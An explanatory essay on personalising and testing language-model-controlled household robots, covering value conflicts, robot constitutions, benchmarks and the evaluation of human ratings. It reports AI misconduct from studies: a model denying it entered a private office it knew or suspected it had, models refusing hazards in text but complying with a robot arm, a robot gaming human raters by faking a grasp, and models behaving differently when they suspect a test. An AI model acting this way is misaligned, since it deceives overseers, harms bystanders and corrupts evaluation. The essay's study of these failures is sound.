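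Personalisation also matters because robots' defaults may not suit their users. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten small open vision-language models that roboticists use, on more than 8,000 household scenes in which two or more values conflict. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can mop the floor first, for safety, or comfort her first. When left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. Neglecting privacy would be a poor default for the MarketWatch reporter who didn't let cleaning robots into the bedroom.

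Han and colleagues then told the models which value to put first. The models chose correctly 65% to 80% of the time when their usual choice already served that value, but only 13% to 25% of the time when their usual choice conflicted with it. In these conflicts, six of the ten models did worse than random guessing, which would have been right about 20% of the time. Misunderstanding explains only part of this, because even when a model could correctly say which value an action served, it followed the instruction in no more than 29% of the conflicts.

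Fine-tuning one of the smallest models on examples from the same collection raised its accuracy in conflicts from 18% to 78%. So a robot can learn to put a user's priorities ahead of its defaults, at least when it chooses from a written list. However, language models wrote the scenes and labelled each action with the value it served, so the 78% measures agreement with those labels, not with the people whose values were at stake.

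To personalise its behaviour, a robot needs information about the user, and a language model may fill gaps in that information with stereotypes. In the discrimination tests, GPT-3.5 predicted that an autistic person would want the robot to keep far away, and it made that prediction for no other group. The therapists in the paralysis study wanted robots to be adjusted to a person's diagnosis in advance. This could spare someone a fright, but it could also make a robot avoid an autistic user who would have liked company. Azeem and colleagues found that more detail doesn't necessarily help, since specific descriptions sometimes produced worse treatment than general ones. They call this a paradox of inclusion.

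A user's personal details can also affect what a model agrees to do. *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts* reports that text models were more willing to help with illicit requests when the user was described in certain ways, such as having a lower-prestige job. A robot that knew its user's occupation might therefore be easier to misuse in some homes than in others.

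Preferences can also be unstable. If 56 of 99 people change their answer within one questionnaire, a robot that stores the first answer as a fact about the user will often be wrong. It would need many observations to tell a lasting preference from a passing one.

The most serious harm from personalising robots is to people other than the user. A perfectly personalised robot would take away someone's wheelchair if its user told it to.

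### Following the majority

A robot could instead do what most people would want. This works from the first day, for guests as well as residents, and requires no personal information. It also avoids most bad choices. GPT-5.6-sol's votes, which were meant to imitate common opinion, picked a behaviour that the person had marked as appropriate 81.5% of the time. This is probably the best starting point for a robot in a hotel lobby that meets each guest for two minutes.

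However, the majority has to be judging the same situation. Choosing whatever was most popular in other scenarios led to a rejected behaviour 44.7% of the time, more often than choosing at random. For example, charging is popular when the robot's battery is low, but people may not want it to leave while they are talking to it.

Even in the right situation, the errors always affect the same people. If the robot charges whenever its battery is low, 11 of the 16 people who gave a first choice get what they wanted every time, and the other five never do. A hotel guest might put up with that for two minutes, but someone who lives with the robot would have to do so every day.

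Majorities can also overlook what matters to the person affected. People who don't use a wheelchair may think moving one into a corner is only a matter of tidiness, while many users regard their wheelchair as almost part of their body. A vote among people who have never needed a wheelchair would be a bad way to decide whether a robot may move one.

### Rules that override preferences

Developers can also give a robot rules that no user may change. The rules can be in ordinary language, because a language model can read them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of rules a constitution. The robot's model receives the rules, a picture, a description of the situation and an instruction, and answers whether the instruction breaks any rule.

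Writing rules for every danger by hand would take too long, so Sermanet and colleagues had models generate them. The researchers started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices, then had an image model add a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote good and bad instructions for the altered scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. Software combined rules from many scenes and left out those that repeated or contradicted others.

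With the best of these constitutions, the model's judgements matched human labels 84.3% of the time, a higher rate than with no rules or with rules people had written. People can also read a rule, argue about it and change it before the robot goes into use, and the robot can name the rule behind a refusal. Rules also protect people who are not giving the orders. One generated constitution includes the rule "obtain consent before performing any actions", which would have ruled out taking a wheelchair without permission.

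Taken literally, the same rule would require a robot to ask before picking up each sock. Rules simple enough to be clear usually give bad results in some cases. Sermanet and colleagues use the example of science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot from injuring a human being. A robot surgeon that obeyed it strictly could refuse to make the first cut in a life-saving operation.

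One way to improve a robot's constitution, its set of written rules, is to have a language model invent a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amend the rule to cover it, and repeat until the model can find no more such situations. Amendments raised one constitution's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%, but they also made the rules longer and more general. Asimov's law ends up allowing injury if it minimises harm overall, so the robot has to weigh one harm against another using the model's judgement, which the rule was supposed to limit.

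A rule is also only as reliable as the model that applies it. If a model doesn't recognise theft when someone describes it as a series of steps, a rule against theft won't stop the robot from stealing. Even in Sermanet and colleagues' best result, the model's judgements differed from people's on roughly one instruction in six. They propose a separate safety system that would check every instruction before it reaches the robot's body, but they did not build one.

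Those human labels came from votes, so in that sense the researchers judged their rules by majority opinion, although they accept that what counts as desirable varies between people and situations. They decline to recommend one constitution for every robot. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever a person comes near, but a hospital robot that did this would be useless.

### Who may make an exception

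Combining the three approaches is more promising than using any one alone. Rules can exclude some behaviour, the user's preferences can decide among what is left, and majority opinion can guide the robot until it learns those preferences. But this doesn't settle which rules a user may set aside. The LIBERO-PeRM benchmark could rank every task above a harmless preference that conflicted with it, but a rule that protects somebody needs more care.

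Suppose a wheelchair user asks the robot to park the chair in the hall overnight because it blocks the way to the bathroom. A rule against ever moving a mobility aid would force the robot to refuse a reasonable request from the person the rule is meant to protect. A rule that requires the user's permission would let the robot help, but the robot would have to know whose chair it is and who is speaking, and it would have to bring the chair back when its owner calls. If the user's brother says she won't mind, the robot should probably ask her.

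It seems reasonable to let people relax rules that protect only themselves. Someone may let a robot with a camera into their own bedroom, but that permission doesn't cover filming a guest who is asleep there. In a shared home, though, few risks affect only one person. The woman crying in the hallway might tell the robot to leave the water on the floor and sit with her. That is mostly her business if she lives alone, but if her elderly father is about to come down the hall, the robot should mop first, or at least warn him.

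## How testing a robot differs from testing a chatbot

Azeem and colleagues used written questions to test language models on harmful commands, and *InterSocialBench* did the same for companion behaviour. Neither study involved a robot. Written tests are quick and cheap, but recent experiments suggest that models look safer in them than they are when controlling a robot.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models from 2026 the same five hazardous tasks in text and while the models controlled a two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of the written requests, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on how they controlled it. When they were told in text that they controlled a robot and were asked for their plan, they refused 84%. Describing a robot in a text test is therefore a poor substitute for testing a model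 while it controls a robot, even a simulated one.

The models often failed to recognise the object that made a task dangerous. This does not fully explain why they rarely refused, because they refused just as rarely when the prompt listed the objects. Sometimes they named an object correctly without working out what would happen to it, and sometimes they seemed to understand but went ahead anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, refused every written request but did not refuse in any of its trials on the real robot.

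In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios and found a similar gap. The models nearly always behaved well in text. When controlling a simulated robot in the same situations, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these are not rates to expect in a home. They attribute the failures mostly to the models' poor understanding of their surroundings. That could explain why Haiku brought the knife, but it does not fully explain why Fable denied entering the office when it at least suspected that it had.

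### What people expect from a body

People also respond differently to a language model when it has a body. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) had 32 people use a version of GPT-3.5 through a chat window, a voice, and Pepper, a humanoid robot that gestures while it speaks. The voice came from the same Pepper behind a black screen, so the main difference between the voice and the robot was whether people could see the robot.

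Each person did one of four tasks with all three versions, in varying order. Some wrote a story with the model, taking turns adding sentences. Others chose what to pack for a trip, followed instructions for making a café drink, or haggled over a second-hand item.

People expected more of the robot, including sophisticated gestures and other non-verbal cues to go with its fluent speech, but Kim and colleagues had deliberately kept its body language basic. People preferred the robot for building a connection and for talking through a decision. They liked it less when it talked at length, made errors in logic or communication, or made them anxious. Some of these faults probably matter less in a chat window, where a reader can skim a long answer.

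The interviews provide most of this evidence, because the ratings varied widely and only about eight people did each task. The researchers also dropped the questionnaire's scale for perceived safety, so no score supports the finding about anxiety. One of the scale's three items ran in the opposite direction to the others, and even after correcting this, they judged that the items (such as "agitated" versus "calm") measured safety poorly.

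The number of failures also differed significantly among the three versions. But the researchers counted interruptions and misheard words as failures, and neither can happen in a chat window. Comparing a chatbot with a talking robot therefore partly tests how well the robot handles speech.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a newer model would probably make fewer logical errors. People may well still want better gestures, since that depends less on the model. Reactions to talking robots have stayed mixed in later work, such as Lockwood and colleagues' study of older adults.

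### Noticing that someone has left

Pepper's users sat in front of it, but a delivery robot has to find its user, who may have gone to another room. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small wheeled robot that had a camera but no arms. A language model chose each action, such as driving forward, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map or sending a message. The robot was simple enough to need no vision-language-action model (VLA), so the test measured the language model's decisions and not the robot's skill at handling objects.

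The researchers divided the job of bringing someone butter into five subtasks and also tested the whole delivery. Each model tried each task five times. Three people also did the tasks by steering the robot through a web page. They had the same tools as the models and no prior knowledge of the tasks or the building. The table shows the results for the three best of the six models.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
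|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms the pickup | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of up to 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
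| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

To notice an absence, the robot had to go to the user's place on the map, see from the camera that nobody was there, and ask where the person was. All six models failed all five times. Five failures are weak evidence about any one model, since a model that noticed the absence 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about once in 20. Thirty failures across six models are much harder to explain by chance.

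The models did almost as badly at waiting for the user to take the butter. Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived, then left for its charging dock six seconds later. A rater who read only the message might have given it full marks, but Grok 4 failed because it left too soon. In its one success, Claude Opus 4.1 told the user that it would leave once they had taken the butter, and then waited.

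The pass-or-fail scores don't show some differences in how the robot failed or succeeded. In one attempt, Opus tentatively identified the right package, tried to get a closer look, got lost and gave up. That counted as a failure, although Sharrock and colleagues note that gathering more information is often better than giving an overconfident answer. They also attribute Opus's 60% on route planning to luck, because when an attempt was failing, the robot sometimes drifted around a corner until it happened to be close enough to pass.

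People failed only on waiting, where they scored 67%. Three operators would get that score if one of them left too soon. The human average also rests on very few attempts.

These scores describe models from 2025 and should not be used to judge current ones. Spatial reasoning, one of the main weaknesses in *Butter-Bench*, has improved a great deal. In *Blueprint-Bench 2*, also from Andon Labs, models draw floor plans from photographs of flats. Gemini 4 Carbon now ties with people at 0.586, on a scale where random answers score 0 and perfect ones score 1. Robot control has improved quickly too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. Within three months, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts rose from a quarter to 43%.

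A model can draw an excellent floor plan without noticing that somebody has left the room, and the newest tests of robot control don't test for this either. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Every model walked to its goal without trouble, but none managed to put even one item of laundry in the washing machine and leave it there. The benchmark checks physical results, such as whether the dish is in the rack and the robot's hands are clear of it, so a robot could meet every criterion and still be bad at waiting for people.

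### What a success rate tells a user

An engineer can use GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes in 100 attempts to compare models, but someone deciding whether to let a robot handle a vase may need to know more. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how non-experts interpret such figures.

They recruited 112 people online and used the answers of 101. Each person considered 16 kitchen-style tasks from published robot evaluations, such as moving a carrot from a sink to a plate. Before each task, participants saw a picture of the robot and some combination of four facts:

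- the robot's estimate of its success rate on this task
- the robot's estimate of how it would most likely fail
- its actual success rate on a similar task
- a description of how it had actually failed on the similar task

Over the 16 tasks, each person saw every combination, including one with no information. They rated their trust in the robot and how comfortable they would be with it doing the task in their home. Then they watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random, weighted by the robot's real success rate, so a robot that succeeded four times in five had an 80% chance of being shown succeeding.

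People used the success rate much as experts would, trusting the robot more and feeling more comfortable with it when the rate was higher. The success rate accounted for about a quarter of the variation in both trust and comfort ratings. The number of facts people saw accounted for only about 1%, so more information did not by itself make them trust a robot. Descriptions of failures did not make people more comfortable, but 63% found descriptions of estimated failures useful and 71% found descriptions of real ones useful. This makes sense because a warning that the robot may drop a vase is useful even if it makes the owner nervous.

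People can trust a robot more without being good at predicting whether it will succeed. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The average success rate was about 66%, so someone who predicted success every time would have done slightly better. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral rating as a prediction of failure. But people may also have been too confident, since the estimated success rate averaged only about 76% when they gave the highest confidence rating.

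The estimates were also probably better than a real robot could provide, because the researchers took them from actual test results and presented them as the robot's own. Even so, participants gave 31 answers favouring real data and 30 favouring estimates. Some said real data helped only if the earlier task was similar enough.

The researchers then asked what else people would want to know. People most often asked for more of the same kind of information, such as further failures or results from related tasks. They also asked about the robot's strength, dexterity, senses and speed, how it coped with unexpected obstacles, how bad its failures were and whether it could recover from them. Eight people wanted to watch it attempt the task repeatedly.

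A success rate counts a robot that stops short of the shelf the same as one that drops the vase. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers also report both the common failures and the worst ones. That would help with safety, but users who care about speed or noise need those reported too. This is another reason to report task success and preference satisfaction separately.

### Few attempts and no way to undo them

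Any success rate is uncertain, and for robots the uncertainty is usually much larger than for chatbots. If a system succeeds with probability $p$ and researchers test it $n$ times, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a robot succeeds half the time, 20 trials give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the measured success rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 72%. With 2,000 trials, the range shrinks to about 48% to 52%. A chatbot can answer 2,000 prompts in parallel within about an hour, but one robot would need six and a half days without a break to complete 2,000 trials at 280 seconds each, the time Bagherieh and colleagues reported for a successful trial with Claude Opus 5.5.

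Testing a robot would also need somebody to put everything back after each trial. Sharrock and colleagues started their robot from the same place each time, with enough battery and the same lighting and obstacles. In an in-person study by Sheidlower and colleagues, a researcher reset the scene every time a robot had tried to put soup cans on a shelf. Small differences in where the cans end up can change the result, whereas a text prompt is identical every time. The people in a study cannot be reset, and someone whom a robot has startled will be watching for it the next time, so the order in which they see different robots matters. Kim and colleagues varied the order for this kind of reason, and changed the topic from a ski trip to a beach or camping trip so that people could not repeat their answers.

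*DrivingBench*, by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, shows how little evidence a physical test may provide. Language models drove a real Toyota Corolla through a course of cones, with a person ready to brake. Each model got up to three attempts in one continuous chat. GPT-6 Astra covered 49% of the course on its first attempt and finished on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 covered 9%, 10% and 45%. Because the models could learn from earlier attempts, the attempts are not independent samples, and the best result measures learning as well as driving.

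The person with the brake is necessary because a crash cannot be undone. Researchers can usually read a chatbot's dangerous answer before anyone acts on it, but a robot's mistake may already have happened by the time anyone sees it. During the *Butter-Bench* tests, a model drove the robot down some stairs. The models began avoiding stairs after the researchers told them that the robot had wheels, but one still drove off the edge of a staircase it had approached to photograph as a warning. A supervisor can prevent such accidents by stopping the robot, but the researchers then have to decide how to score the attempt without knowing what the robot would have done next.

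Simulation removes much of the cost and danger, and it can be accurate. NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order on its simulated RoboLab benchmark as on RoboArena, which uses real robots. Sun and colleagues also ran 864 trials on a physical robot. When the models set the gripper's position, they refused 18% of real trials and 19% of simulated ones. When they set the angle of each joint, they refused 41% of real trials and 31% of simulated ones. Refusals were more common with joint control in both settings, but the simulation understated the increase.

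People are harder to simulate. A simulator can record a gripper's speed and that it passed 20 centimetres from someone's face, but it cannot measure how that would feel to a real person. Distance and timing are part of a robot's behaviour, as Grok 4's six-second wait showed, and a transcript leaves most of them out. For example, it would contain the same words, "here is your tea", whether the robot stopped at arm's length or pushed the cup against the user's chest.

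### What the camera misses

Researchers who want human judgements of movement usually show people videos, which are cheaper than live trials and easy to replay. But a rater can judge only what the camera shows. OpenAI described an example in 2017 from its early work with DeepMind on learning from human comparisons (Christiano et al.), which helped to establish RLHF. People watched short clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it.

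From the camera's angle, a robot hand in front of the object looked much like a hand grasping it, so people sometimes preferred clips of the false grasp. The reward model learned to score the false grasp highly, and training made the robot do it more often. None of this required the robot to intend any deception. More raters watching from the same angle would have made the same mistake. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

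A second camera would also have exposed the trick. But more cameras won't show how hard a robot grips someone's arm or, if the clip has no sound, whether its motors are loud enough to wake a baby. Developers can measure force and noise with sensors, but they have to ask the person next to the robot how its movements feel.

The in-person study by Sheidlower and colleagues offers some evidence on whether people who watch a video give the same ratings as people in the room. Fourteen people watched the arm with the soup cans in a university lobby and answered some of the questions from the online study. Most found all four kinds of information useful, as most online participants had. But they also brought up the space the robot would need, which nobody had mentioned online, and their worries about failure were more personal. One imagined a can falling on their ceramic tile floor.

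This suggests that videos are good enough for finding out what most people want to know, and that being near a robot makes people think more about damage and space. It does not show that live and video ratings match, because the people in the lobby watched a different robot, there were only 14 of them, and nobody rated the same movement both live and on video. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted and enjoyed physically present robots more than virtual ones, which is a reason to expect at least some difference.

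Whether that difference matters depends on what the ratings are for. If seeing a robot in person raised every rating by one point, the order of the movements would stay the same, so a developer could still use videos to learn which of two movements people prefer. But, as with Bradley-Terry scores, the order would not show whether either movement is acceptable.

The shift may also differ between movements. A fast movement close to the body could be much more alarming in person than on video, while a slow one across the room might seem the same, so even how people rank the movements could change. This is a particular concern for the feedback that people with paralysis gave Shankar and colleagues on recordings. Their comments on how often the robot should announce what it was doing are probably fairly reliable, since they could hear the announcements, but their preferred distance from the robot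 needs checking with the robot in the room.

Developers could still collect most ratings by video and have the same people rate a small sample of the movements in person. If the two sets of ratings agreed on speed but not on distance, for example, the developers would know to trust the video ratings for speed but not for distance.

### What carries over from testing text

The false grasp also has a close equivalent in text. A chatbot can write a confident explanation that looks right to a rater who does not know the subject, and training can then reward the confidence. In both cases, the rater needs a way to check the result, such as a second camera for the robot or a reference book for the chatbot.

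Much of the rest of good test design is the same for robots and chatbots. Raters should not know which system produced the behaviour, and they should not all come from the developers' own team. The test should include situations the system has not practised. Artificial Analysis, for example, gives each model five practice attempts per task and then scores it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. Tired raters are a problem in both settings, but watching two robots lay a table takes longer than reading two paragraphs.

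Language models used as judges also need checking in both robot and chatbot tests. Sun and colleagues used one to label the simulated trials from their transcripts, but labelled the physical trials from both transcripts and video. They warn that a model may refuse more often when it suspects a test, as can also happen in chatbot tests, so real refusal rates could be even lower than the low rates they measured.

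Text tests remain useful as a first filter. If a model agrees to take away someone's wheelchair, its developers have found a problem without putting a robot or a wheelchair user at risk. If it refuses, they still have to test what it does when it controls a robot, is told only to clear the hallway, and there is a wheelchair in the way.
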